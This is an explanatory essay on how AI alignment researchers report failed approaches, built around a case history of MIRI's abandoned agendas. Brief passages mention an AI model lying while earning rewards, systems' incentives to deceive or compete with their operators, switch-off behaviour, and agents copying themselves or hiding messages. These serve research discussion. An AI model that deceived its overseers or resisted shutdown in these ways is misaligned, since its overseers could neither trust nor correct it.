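# How AI alignment researchers report and abandon approaches that do not work

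## What does it mean to say that an alignment approach has failed?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. A company may want a model that gives true answers, but if it trains the model on human raters' approval, the model can learn to give confident but wrong answers that raters approve of. Many alignment researchers expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work that people do, and want methods that would still work for such a system. Alignment is narrower than AI safety. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent harm from AI, including company procedures and governance standards, and "alignment" for the technical problem.

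Nobody has a general solution to AI alignment, so researchers pursue many approaches at once, and some do not work. Researchers sometimes announce that a line of work has failed, stalled or lost priority, and move on to something else. In these announcements, "failed" may mean that a proof rules the approach out, that the team lost patience, or that a grant ended. Each reason has different implications for a newcomer deciding whether to try the same approach.

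### Research programmes and the work inside them

An alignment failure can be the failure of a single project or of a research programme, which is a sustained line of work held together by shared problems, methods and reasons to expect success. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey of the field, uses "research agenda" for nearly the same thing and acknowledges that the boundaries are messy. Similar methods, similar aims, or simply the same leaders and collaborators can define an agenda. The survey's example of a coherent agenda is the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside neural networks. Its example of a loose one is "iterative alignment", the adjustment of models' outputs by training teams at most AI companies, which has no leader. Nobody is in a position to declare a programme without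 a leader a failure, whatever the evidence, whereas a project normally has somebody who can report how it ended.

The kind of work matters as much as its size, because it determines what can go wrong and who is able to notice.

Formal work produces definitions, theorems and proofs. A competent mathematician has a fair chance of finding a mistake in a proof, so the greater danger is a correct theorem about the wrong object. Alex Altair discusses his own work of this kind in *Agent foundations*, named after the mathematical and philosophical study of what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason, decide and trust itself. He uses almost entirely mathematical methods to try to understand something in the real world, and he is still working out which mathematical objects are the right ones. A commenter objected that without experiments he could go on proving lemmas forever and never discover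 that the theory was unsuited to its purpose. Altair replied that he had no theory yet that made strong claims, so there was nothing to check. He had spent a little over three years on the work and thought it might take a few more. His reply is reasonable, but it partly supports the objection, because during those years an outsider cannot tell whether the work is making progress.

Conceptual work tries to find the right questions and definitions before anyone can prove or measure anything. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, defines it as work that people have to evaluate by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or proof settles the matter. Einstein's theory of relativity was conceptually novel but falls outside this definition, because physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics. Carlsmith considers the human record at judging conceptual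 research fairly weak, and points to the persistent disagreements in philosophy and futurism. He also places several attempts to formalise agency and logical uncertainty in this category, although he counts mathematics itself among the fields that people judge well. The two classifications are compatible because a reader of such a paper has to judge whether the definitions capture what anyone cares about, as well as whether the theorem follows from them.

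In experimental work, researchers train or probe real systems and measure what happens. Bugs, noise and unfair comparisons can spoil the results, but an outsider with the code and the model can find many of these faults, and Carlsmith stresses that researchers can run such experiments at computer speed. The weak point is that what is measured can differ from what matters. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and warns that these tests are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. The study did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training on other tasks. It looked for side effects only in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following, so damage to other abilities could have gone unnoticed.

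The boundaries between categories of alignment research are not sharp. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) uses only two, conceptual and applied. A reader who replied to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong argued that ordinary science also relies heavily on conceptual progress. Work can also move between categories. Carlsmith notes that better AI models have let researchers test ideas about deception and oversight that they could once only debate.

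A judgement that a whole approach has failed is harder to check than most of the work behind it. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Deciding whether a research direction deserves more effort is fuzzy, unlike checking a proof, and the paper lists it among the tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. That caution applies to people who doubt an approach as much as to those who support it.

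### Six verdicts

Announcements of failure tend to run together six different claims. The examples here are invented.

In the strongest sense, an approach has failed when someone has refuted it. Suppose a team says it can guarantee an honest model by rewarding only the answers that two separate checkers accept. A colleague then describes a model that would earn every reward while lying about the one subject neither checker knows about. That single counterexample refutes the guarantee. A proof of impossibility would also refute an approach, and so would an experiment in which the approach had a fair chance to work and did not. But a refutation holds only if its premises do. Someone who wants to continue has to say which premise to give up. They might look for checkers with different blind spots, or promise only that the model will usually be honest.

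Quite often an approach has stalled, meaning that nobody has refuted it but nobody can make further progress on it. For example, four researchers might spend three years looking for a definition of "goal" that fits people, companies and computer programs. Every definition they try implies either that a thermostat has goals or that some people don't, but they cannot show that the next one will have the same problem. Good evidence for a stall is a record of distinct attempts and where each broke down, especially if groups working separately hit the same obstacle. A few years with little output from two people is poor evidence, because hard problems also look like that shortly before they are solved. A newcomer can still take up a stalled approach, but needs the record of past attempts and an idea that isn't in it.

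An approach can also be making progress, but too slowly. A group might close a project after its best year because it thinks its theory needs another fifteen years and expects AGI in eight. That judgment depends on two forecasts, one about the approach and one about AGI. To support it, the group would have to compare its past rate of progress with the problems that remain, and explain why it expects AGI in eight years. Someone who expects AGI later, or who thinks half a theory would be useful, could continue the work without disputing any technical point. Whether the group was right to stop depends partly on what else it could do in that time.

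An approach can also work but count as a failure because a simpler method does better. For example, a tool that reads a model's internal activity might flag 80% of the model's wrong answers, while asking the model how sure it is flags 85%, with no more false alarms, and takes almost no extra work. To show this kind of failure, researchers compare the approach with a baseline, which is a simpler or standard method, on the same task and data, with similar effort spent on tuning both. To justify continuing, a researcher needs a task on which the baseline does badly or a benefit that the comparison did not measure. The comparison requires a shared measure of success, so researchers seldom reach this verdict in conceptual work.

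Bad execution is the most hopeful diagnosis, because it leaves the approach untested. For example, a project might train an AI reviewer to spot faulty proofs and find that it does no better than chance. Months later, an engineer discovers that a script had shuffled the training labels. The obvious next step is to fix the script and run the project again. But any team can blame execution for a disappointing result, so the claim is credible only when someone identifies a specific fault large enough to explain that result. Repeating the work without the fault gives even better evidence. Usually only the people who did the work can supply this evidence.

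Finally, an approach may be said to have failed because the people or the money went elsewhere. For example, the only two researchers who understand a method might take other jobs, and their institute might list the project as complete, even though its last report contains no bad result. The evidence of failure is then a departure, a reorganisation or the end of a grant, with no technical finding to explain it. This tells an outsider little about the approach, though it may be weak evidence against it, since the people who know a method best may leave because they have privately lost faith in it. A successor has to find new funding and recover know-how that the papers probably omit, so talking to the former researchers may be more useful than reading their publications.

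Real announcements combine these claims. In its review of 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit then based in Berkeley, reported that research it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". MIRI (2020) quotes its executive director, Nate Soares, as saying that neither he nor his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to keep their main efforts there. Soares did not know whether to blame the team's implementation, the difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory, and he added that the work was moving too slowly for the time he thought was left. His statement is consistent with bad execution, a stall or an unsound approach. It is reliable evidence that two well-informed people had lost hope, but it does not establish how much of their pessimism others should share. The term "dead end" has the same limitation, because it describes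 an approach whose own researchers no longer expect further work on it to reach its goal, whatever their reasons.

### Saying so, stopping and starting again

Researchers may declare that an approach has failed, stop working on it, or start again with new assumptions, but they do not always do all three. After Soares's verdict, some MIRI staff tried to rescue the 2017 research, some turned to different experiments and some left, while the institute as a whole was still looking for a new plan. A team can also deprioritise an approach, which means moving some or all of its effort elsewhere without claiming that the approach cannot work.

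Stopping without saying so is the hardest of these to detect. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists agendas known to be inactive under "Graveyard" and has a separate heading for organisations that are active but published no technical safety work that year. The survey draws only on public information, and from that alone, a group that has given up can look the same for a long time as one that keeps its results private.

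To restart after a failure, a team has to drop the assumption that failed and keep working on the same problem. The team with the two checkers would do this if it stopped assuming that separate checkers have separate blind spots and looked for a way to make sure they do. Moving to robot safety instead would teach nobody anything more about honest models, and hiring two new checkers and carrying on as before would keep the failed assumption. A restart therefore requires a fairly exact account of what failed, and "we lost hope" doesn't identify which assumption to drop.

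### Why the distinction matters in a small field

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025, up from about 300 in 2022. The count is rough because its author estimated each organisation's staff from team pages, LinkedIn and published output. A commenter noticed that the figures for earlier years kept rising and suggested that the current total might be 50 to 100% too low. The total also depends heavily on who is included. Arb Research guesses that more than 500 people at the AI companies work on iterative alignment alone.

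Far fewer people work on any individual approach. Arb Research estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, 10 to 20 on testing whether AI agents can copy themselves, and 1 to 10 on testing whether models can hide messages in their outputs. When five people hold most of the knowledge about a method and drop it without writing down why, the next group has nobody to ask and may well spend years on the same obstacle.

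Large, well-funded sciences waste effort too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light. Physicists widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Physics recovered because its hypotheses are comparatively easy to test and many people kept testing them. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers cannot count on the same correction, because an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake.

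Independent checks are also rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. The sample was small and only one person coded it, and Navaie's margin of error allows for up to about 28% of papers citing such a check. Publication bias, the tendency for successes to be published more often than failures, makes the record even less complete.

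Repeating a failed project can still be worthwhile. A badly executed experiment needs a second attempt, and a stalled idea may deserve another look once there are better models to test it on. But a second attempt at a refuted approach, on the same premises, will fail for the same reason as the first. A newcomer can tell these cases apart only if the people who stopped recorded what they tried and what they concluded.

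## What did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute abandon, and what did it say?

MIRI has changed its main line of work several times since 2000 and has usually said so publicly. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, explained his first reversal in a series of essays, and a researcher explained a later one in a personal post. When its largest project failed, MIRI gave outsiders a few paragraphs about the research, which they had never seen.

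### The plan to build AI as fast as possible

Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. He assumed that a mind smarter than a human's would also be more moral, so it should be built as soon as possible. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he recalls that between 1996 and 2000 he wanted a superintelligence built by any method that looked as if it might work, including evolutionary programming, improvised rules of thumb and open-source code, preferably in combination. In July 2001, he announced a project to create a programming language called Flare (Yudkowsky, 2001, *Fwd: flare announcement*). According to the Kurzweil Library's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched*, Flare would let an AI examine and alter its own source code. Someone who read the documentation years later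 knew of no working language that had come out of the project.

A month before the Flare announcement, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out a near-book-length design for an AI that would stay benevolent even if it became far more intelligent than people. Yudkowsky still treated this work as insurance in case he was wrong. *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* describes how having this contingency plan let him admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, then 20%, and revise his arguments for going ahead each time. He gave up the idea of a vast open-source AI project but still meant to start coding as soon as the institute had the money.

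In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) writes that he broke with his earlier approach in late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that, to the extent they were coherent at all, they would have ended in disaster. He calls the right response "Halt, melt, and catch fire", meaning to stop, no longer rely on any belief that depends on the broken assumption, and think again from the beginning. The institute turned to what is now called alignment around 2003.

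This was a refutation by argument, not experiment. It was also a full restart, because Yudkowsky dropped the assumption that intelligence brings morality but kept the aim of a good outcome from advanced AI. His homepage told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

The warning did not reach everyone who found the documents. About ten years later, a reader followed a link from the institute's own FAQ to *Creating Friendly AI* and asked on LessWrong, in a discussion titled *CFAI doc in SIAI FAQ*, whether it was still worth reading. One reply said that Yudkowsky thought not. Another called it obsolete and said it had largely been replaced by a later proposal, in which an AI would act on an extrapolation of what people want instead of on their literal wishes. But some readers still valued the document, and one reported that a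 few people at the institute thought it made points that appeared nowhere else. The copy that carries MIRI's present name has no notice at the start that its author had moved on.

Yudkowsky wrote his account of 2002 six years later and is the only witness to his change of mind, so the account is more useful for understanding why people put off such admissions than as a record of what happened. He writes that someone who hopes to build AGI and says "I'm not ready to write code" immediately loses status among both colleagues and the public. He also thinks he lost time by admitting his error a little at a time, because no single moment was large enough to force a new plan. Frankly admitting an error shows that someone can change course, but it is little evidence that the new course is right. In a comment on the 2008 essay, a reader asked how far Yudkowsky's past failures had lowered his confidence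 in his current thinking. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that he has made dramatic, seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, without obviously having learned from the earlier ones.

### Eight problems from machine learning

From about 2006 to 2012 MIRI mainly tried to build communities around risks to humanity's survival and around clear thinking. It made agent foundations its main research from 2013 and published an agenda for it in 2014. Two years later it added a second agenda, "Alignment for advanced machine learning systems", or AAMLS, which MIRI's *New paper* promised about half of the institute's research time. Jessica Taylor wrote it with Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. They had in mind a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and descends from the machine learning of the day. The eight problems were:

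- inductive ambiguity identification: getting a system to notice when its training data leave a new case undecided, and to tell its operators;
- robust human imitation: training a system to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks;
- informed oversight: training a system to act in ways that help a human overseer judge its performance;
- generalizable environmental goals: giving a system goals about the state of the world instead of about its own sensory data;
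- conservative concepts: teaching a system categories that leave out strange borderline cases;
- impact measures: rewarding a system for reaching its goal with few side effects;
- mild optimization: getting a system to stop once it has achieved its goal pretty well;
- averting instrumental incentives: removing a system's default reasons to deceive its operators or compete with them for resources.

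Two of these differ in how a cooking robot with an empty fridge would treat the family cat. A robot that can identify ambiguity notices that it doesn't know whether the cat counts as food, and asks, while one with conservative concepts assumes the cat isn't food. MIRI added that nobody yet knew how to formalise the second kind of reasoning.

By 2017 Taylor, officially the project's leader, was no longer working on it. In *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda*, Taylor (2017) spoke for herself and not for MIRI. She had posted some concrete ideas about inductive ambiguity identification on a research forum, but in retrospect that line of work seemed to her like a dead end, "though I'm not highly confident of this judgment". She and her colleagues had come to understand many of the other problems slightly better, but their understanding was still vague and had not led towards solutions.

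Her main explanation was that the problems were very hard, which she attributed to how she had chosen them. She had picked most of them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable. The case for a typical problem was that an existing method had a flaw and that people somehow did better. In agent foundations, by contrast, researchers had started from a strong intuition that a solution existed. Her example was logical induction, MIRI's theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Before the theory existed, people could already feel sure that some method would get such probabilities right in the long run. She conceded that strong intuitions can be wrong, but said that they have a definite model behind them and that working on the problem tests it.

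She also had no clear standard for a solution. She was not sure that the problem of environmental goals could be stated mathematically. When she tried to picture a satisfying answer to the hardest problems, such as a design with a proof that it would work, she could not imagine the proof's premises or conclusion. She took this as a sign that the difficulty was philosophical, and that formalising current ideas would fail because the ideas were confused.

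Taylor also wrote that she kept finding other things better to think about than this work. Starting around September 2016, she turned to logical induction, the disagreement between Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and strategy. She thought this was mostly the right use of her time, but it "made the official story somewhat misleading".

That admission makes the lack of progress weaker evidence against the agenda. MIRI had told the public that half its research time would go to the agenda, so an outsider who later saw few results would have concluded that a team had made a serious attempt and failed. But the team's leader had spent most of the period on something else. She would reply that she drifted away because she found so little to work with in the problems. That is some evidence about them, though less than a year of concentrated work would have given. She also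 made her comparison with agent foundations after seeing which problems had led to progress, and MIRI had worked on those for longer.

Taylor still recommended the paper to people new to the field, and advised those from machine learning to think about its problems alongside those of other agendas. Researchers outside MIRI were also working on several of the eight problems. MIRI had matched informed oversight and impact measures to problems in "Concrete problems in AI safety", an agenda led by Dario Amodei and Chris Olah at Google Brain. By the distinctions drawn earlier, then, AAMLS had stalled at one institute after a fairly light attempt.

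### The research MIRI kept private

MIRI called 2017 a big transitional year, in which it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. The public heard little about them until November 2018, when Soares (2018) described the new directions in *2018 Update* and explained why he would not give more detail. The new directions grew out of ideas that Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Soares each had, and Fallenstein had begun their predecessor about three years earlier.

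Almost all modern AI systems learn by gradient descent, which reduces a network's errors through a huge number of small adjustments. Nobody designs the resulting computations, and they are hard to read. Soares and his colleagues were looking for an entirely new foundation for optimisation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent and easier to align from the start. They also wanted to find parts of cognition that could be made transparent without returning to the hand-written symbolic AI of earlier decades. They were also running experiments on alignment problems they considered deeper than any researchers had previously put into a computer environment. Soares did not expect any of this work to recognise pictures of cats soon. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic.

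Soares called the purpose of the research deconfusion, which meant reaching the point where one can think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student can now learn to handle from a textbook. He conceded that this kind of progress was hard to demonstrate, and that for the moment one had to infer it mostly from abstract arguments, with only weak support from working demonstrations. Still, he wrote that nobody involved expected the research to die out soon, and that some hoped it might open a way to the whole list of basic alignment problems.

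Soares did make one concrete claim, that while working mainly on the new directions he had come across a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which concerns how an AI system can trust the successors it builds to preserve the properties that matter. In an appeal for donations the same month, MIRI (2018) described several newly published results as relatively small compared with his forthcoming paper on the solution. Soares promised the paper "soon. Or, at least, eventually". It was still unpublished more than a year later, and MIRI did not include it in its highlights of its researchers' public work in 2020. A published proof would have let outside mathematicians check at least one result of the private research.

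MIRI had decided to make most of its research "nondisclosed by default", keeping results inside the institute unless somebody specifically decided to release them. Soares argued that explaining half-formed ideas takes time that could go into having better ones, and that most other researchers had no use for them anyway. He also said that successful work on alignment might help people build more powerful AI, and gave two examples from mathematics to show how insights differ in this respect. Interval arithmetic, which tracks the possible error in a calculation, makes computers more reliable without making them faster, so insights like that would be safe to share. Probability theory was central to the discovery of machine learning, although nobody could have predicted this from the theory alone. Soares did not know which kind of insight MIRI would find.

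His most unusual reason was that researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. They reported thinking more freely when MIRI set up closed rooms and retreats, where everyone understood that no idea would be shared outside without a laborious process.

Soares also listed the policy's drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, raise money and get criticism from researchers elsewhere, and other groups would miss out on any benefit from its insights. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought that faster research would more than make up for them. His list did not include what outsiders would lose if the research failed.

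His favourite comparison for MIRI's work was the notebooks of Michael Faraday, the nineteenth-century physicist whose intuitions about electricity and magnetism James Clerk Maxwell later turned into equations. He argued that practical scientists could safely ignore the notebooks and wait for the equations. But by his own account, Maxwell got to the equations by reading Faraday. If the first researcher gives up and the notebooks stay private, nobody else can use them to finish the work.

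In December 2019, MIRI quoted Soares as reporting "a sense of steady progress", meaning that he felt less confused each week than the week before (MIRI, 2019). For instance, he would find that a single branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. But progress had been slower than he expected, and he was disappointed not to have had more exciting results by then, though he forecast some "before too long". On the strength of this outlook, the institute was growing. It expected a research team of 20 by February 2020 and about ten more hires by the end of 2021, and it planned to spend $6.8 million in 2020, up from around $6 million.

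### The verdict of December 2020

A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". His statement is nearly all that outsiders have to go on.

Soares judged that the project had failed because he and Yudkowsky had lost hope in it. He did not say that the new foundation for optimisation was impossible, or describe a test that it had failed. The two men had not found something better either, and MIRI reported that its research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals in the field. The project had therefore fallen below some absolute level of promise. A MIRI employee later described two such levels. An idea with "a tiny scrap of hope" deserved funding, while one with significant hope would become the focus of the whole institute. By late 2020 the 2017 directions no longer met the higher standard, though they might still meet the lower one. On that account, "failed"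 was a strong word for what had happened, which was that MIRI had deprioritised them.

Soares could not say whether the execution, the domain or the theory was to blame, and there is no reason to doubt him. But MIRI had built software so that it could test its intuitions and revise them quickly. After more than three years, the people running those tests still could not tell from them whether the theory or their own work was at fault. This suggests either that the experiments were poor at separating the two or that the project never got far enough to run the decisive ones.

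The theory apparently fared best. According to MIRI, Soares and many others still had some hope in it, and thought that somebody might rescue the projects by correcting mistakes in how the team had approached the research. This is slightly at odds with his suggestion that the theory itself might be unsound. He may have privately favoured the other two explanations, or the researchers may have been slow to give up ideas they had spent years on.

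Soares lost hope partly because he thought the work was too slow to finish before AGI arrived. He gave no date for AGI and no estimate of the remaining work. Two years earlier he had reported significant disagreement inside MIRI about when AGI would arrive, so the same rate of progress could have looked adequate to one colleague and hopeless to another. He had also cited urgency in 2018 as a reason to hire people for the project. The two arguments are compatible, since a short deadline is a reason to choose work that seems fast and to drop it if it turns out to be slow, but both depend on how good the estimate of the work's speed is.

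That estimate had rested on Soares's feeling, in 2019, that he was less confused each week. Progress in this kind of work may well feel like that, but so can polishing a framework that leads nowhere. When MIRI reported in 2020 that senior staff had grown more pessimistic "after pushing more on these lines of research", it named no result or obstacle that had changed their minds, so an outsider can tell that a forecast failed but not what refuted it.

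A lack of money did not end the project. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, which was more than it had estimated a year earlier, mostly because it had relocated staff and taken precautions during the COVID-19 pandemic. It projected spending $6 million to $7.5 million in 2021. The foundation Open Philanthropy had given it $4.38 million during 2020, and MIRI held no formal winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before making its case to donors. Some of the project's staff left because MIRI was turning away from the work that suited them best, but it did not say how many.

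In its newsletter, MIRI put it more gently, writing of "less concrete progress than we expected" and saying it was "scaling back" the work. Both versions are accurate, but a subscriber who read only the newsletter would have pictured a smaller setback than the one Soares described.

### Agent foundations did not end in 2020

An employee of MIRI wrote in an online discussion that the institute was scaling back the directions it had begun in 2017 but was still pursuing agent foundations and the related problems of embedded agency, which concern agents that are part of the world they reason about. The person who started the discussion had, like some other readers, taken the announcement to mean that MIRI had given up on agent foundations. He replied that he had meant the term broadly, for any research into what agency is at the most basic level, which would include the 2017 work.

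This misunderstanding was easy to make. MIRI had adopted the name "agent foundations" for its 2014 agenda partly to distinguish it from the 2016 agenda. Soares then told readers that the new directions approached the same sort of problem in new ways, and that anyone who was not excited by logical induction would probably not be excited by them. Because he disclosed no technical details, outsiders had little to go on except this resemblance.

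MIRI's review of 2020 contained evidence for the correction. The public work MIRI found most interesting that year was Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way of modelling agents, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning that covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. The 2020 verdict applied to neither. But the correction is incomplete, because agent foundations had stopped being the institute's main focus in 2017. An employee later wrote that MIRI as a whole had diversified away from the 2014 agenda years before. The work continued because individual researchers believed in it.

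### Could anyone outside judge the work?

The dispute about MIRI's private research began well before the failure. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* reports that several donors had raised concerns about it, including that they lacked the data to compare MIRI with other places to give. The review adds that a widely read survey of alignment research in 2019 had prominently made the same complaint.

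The survey's author refused to fund people merely because they said they were doing good work. A group might also stay silent because it had nothing fit to publish, enjoyed believing it had exciting secrets, or was hiding something bad. MIRI's researchers seemed intelligent, which suggested that they at least believed in their work, but many talented groups in the past had spent years in isolation on something pointless. The author also thought that hiding the best work could make the field look barren to newcomers, and gave little weight to an organisation's own reports of progress, because they varied mainly with how much it liked to promote itself.

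In a detailed reply, one supporter of MIRI argued that secrecy had deprived it of little outside scrutiny, because only a few people, such as Christiano, Wei Dai and Stuart Armstrong, had engaged with its work when it published freely. Christiano and Dai had mostly said that they did not see why the work would succeed, and nobody had shown that it must fail. He also argued that MIRI's caution did not mean it lacked results, since it had taken almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction, when it plainly did have results. Finally, he noted that Soares had volunteered in a fundraising appeal that progress was slower than expected, which someone overselling the work would be unlikely to do.

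These are reasonable points, and the first counts against the view that publication brings scrutiny by itself. But it overlooks what logical induction had done for MIRI's reputation. According to participants in the same discussion, Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of the institute's earlier research and made a substantial donation after its reviewers saw the paper. Outside review of MIRI was rare, but in this case a published result changed a funder's opinion of its work.

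The supporter also wrote that, without honest yearly reports, he feared suddenly learning that MIRI had realised over several years that its research was doomed. He did get yearly reports, and within about a year one of them announced the failure. This counts in MIRI's favour, since a group that only wanted to protect its secrets or its income could have gone on reporting steady progress. It also shows the limits of reports that don't describe the research. Readers in December 2019 could judge the author's candour but not the research, and his forecast was wrong.

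MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) shows that the institute had a practice of publicly predicting how much progress it would make in different research areas. Garrabrant took over this job from Soares in early 2018. Such predictions disclose almost nothing technical, yet readers can score them a year later, which they can't do with a statement as vague as "Exciting results before too long".

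### From research to policy

The institute did not find a replacement quickly. In 2021 and 2022 it supported agent foundations and the 2017 directions on a smaller scale, explored other ideas, and published arguments about why alignment is hard. When an employee was asked during this period about MIRI's plan for solving alignment, the employee said it did not have one. MIRI was ready to fund ideas that showed a little promise, at MIRI or elsewhere, and to commit everything if one of them began to look much better.

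In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had recently become chief executive, announced that MIRI would now try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans, and would explain the danger to a wide public. Research would continue, but policy and communications would probably come first. Bourgon's reasons were that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and slightly more hopeful about persuading the public. Some of the staff had found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 more impressive than they expected, and had been surprised by how seriously policymakers and ordinary people took the risk of extinction.

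Bourgon applied to the whole field the deadline argument that Soares had applied to one project in 2020. MIRI thought the field very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median expectation was nine years until AGI, and the mean was 14.6. Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further and believed that humanity should not attempt technical alignment at all at its current level of intelligence. They wanted people to enhance human minds first and leave alignment to those with enhanced minds.

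One dissenter at MIRI wrote, alongside the announcement, that the institute's advantage in the medium to long term was in research, which should remain a substantial focus, with more empirical work and more help for regulators. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and would succeed mainly in discouraging people from technical research. Any announcement of failure could discourage people in this way. A newcomer who hears that the field's oldest institute has lost hope may mistake this for a technical finding, when the announcement combined a forecast about time with a judgement about where a small organisation could do the most good.

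Around the turn of 2026 a MIRI employee, speaking only for himself, defended part of the institute's record to a sceptical donor. He said one research push had been "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. He described it as an ambitious project for many people, built on a speculative idea that might have turned out to be amazing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, but the institute dates its project to 2017 to 2020, so he may have meant the end of that project or a later attempt. He was much happier with the agent foundations team, whose ideas he thought had become basic to discussions of agency in AI.

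An unlikely project can be worth trying even if it fails, and a funder who supports only safe projects will never find out which of the unlikely ones work. But to judge whether a failed project was worth trying, an outsider needs to know the odds the researchers gave it beforehand and what else they could have done with the money. The employee said that colleagues seemed pretty well calibrated when they gave a project a percentage chance of working out, but he gave no figures. In 2018 Soares had written only that MIRI's approaches "have a shot".

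The same donor asked for a list of projects with their costs and results. The employee replied that MIRI published no exhaustive list because it wanted room to try many odd things without justifying each one, not because it feared speeding up dangerous AI. He said it expected money mainly from people who were content with that. As recent achievements he named the work of MIRI's technical governance team and the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue for stopping the race to superintelligence. He wrote that MIRI intended to try things unlike anything it had done before, so he could offer few analogies from its past to help an outsider judge its future projects.

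## What counts as progress in formal and conceptual work?

Theorems about AI can be correct and increasingly hard to prove without helping anyone control the systems that companies build. Suppose a mathematician wants to know when an advanced AI would let people switch it off. She models the AI as an agent that pursues one numerical goal but is unsure what the goal is, and proves that such an agent allows the switch-off whenever it thinks its operators know better. Over the next two years, she extends the theorem to agents with several goals and then to groups of agents. These results won't help anyone switch off the systems that companies end up building if those systems contain nothing that corresponds to her numerical goal.

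She made steady progress by the standards of mathematics, where a good result follows from its assumptions and interests other mathematicians. But she could not learn from her proofs whether the assumptions fit the AI systems she cared about. Conceptual work has even weaker internal checks. Soares relied on feeling less confused each week as a sign of progress, and Taylor could not picture what a solution to her hardest problems would look like. Alignment researchers therefore disagree about what else could show that a theory is progressing.

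### Agent foundations without experiments

Altair argues in *Agent foundations* that he is trying to use mathematics to explain something real, which fits neither of the usual pictures of research. In one, scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, and then test its predictions. In the other, mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe anything real. Altair has never thought that his next step should be an experiment, and when people ask which experiments he plans, he feels as if they had asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype.

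One of his reasons is that powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He thinks today's AI models don't show the phenomenon he is after. He also believes the field lacks understanding, not data. Researchers already know the mathematics of computation and have spent their lives among agents, so he thinks the answers follow from what they know, just as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms. Chemistry was different, because everyday observation could never have identified the right theory of matter.

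Altair's model is the theory of computation. Once mathematicians had a definition of computation that captured what they wanted to build, they could prove important things about it without testing them empirically. They invented programming languages that could express any computation before anyone had built a general-purpose computer. Altair thinks that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out much of this theory without transistors if they had needed it to save the world. Archimedes probably could not have, because nothing in his life would have suggested a computing machine.

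The longest reply came from someone outside the field, who argued that such examples suffer from a selection effect. People remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that never did. The critic added that most physicists have needed constant correction by experiment, and that the Einstein story admirers of pure thought like to recall is only one story from one science. When asked what he would have done if observations had contradicted general relativity, Einstein said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat formal definition, since many other intuitive ideas have proved hard to formalize.

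The critic also pointed out that theorists can already test their ideas about agency on people and current AI models. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why anyone should trust it about the first AGI. How far any of these systems behave like agents is also an open question, and the critic thought that pure reasoning could not answer it.

Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, because both reason about extremes that nobody can test. Altair answered that he wanted a general theory of agency that could make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. The commenter asked for examples. A researcher offered a prediction he had made from ideas close to agent foundations. He had predicted that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at approximating the universal distribution, an idealised method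 of prediction. Apparently they are, but he called the evidence very loose.

Defenders of theory cite historical examples. One listed Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Turing's machines and Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The defender also argued that most experiments fail too, so a low success rate doesn't rule out an approach if its rare successes are valuable enough. A critic answered that scientists accepted these ideas only after experiments had tested and corrected them.

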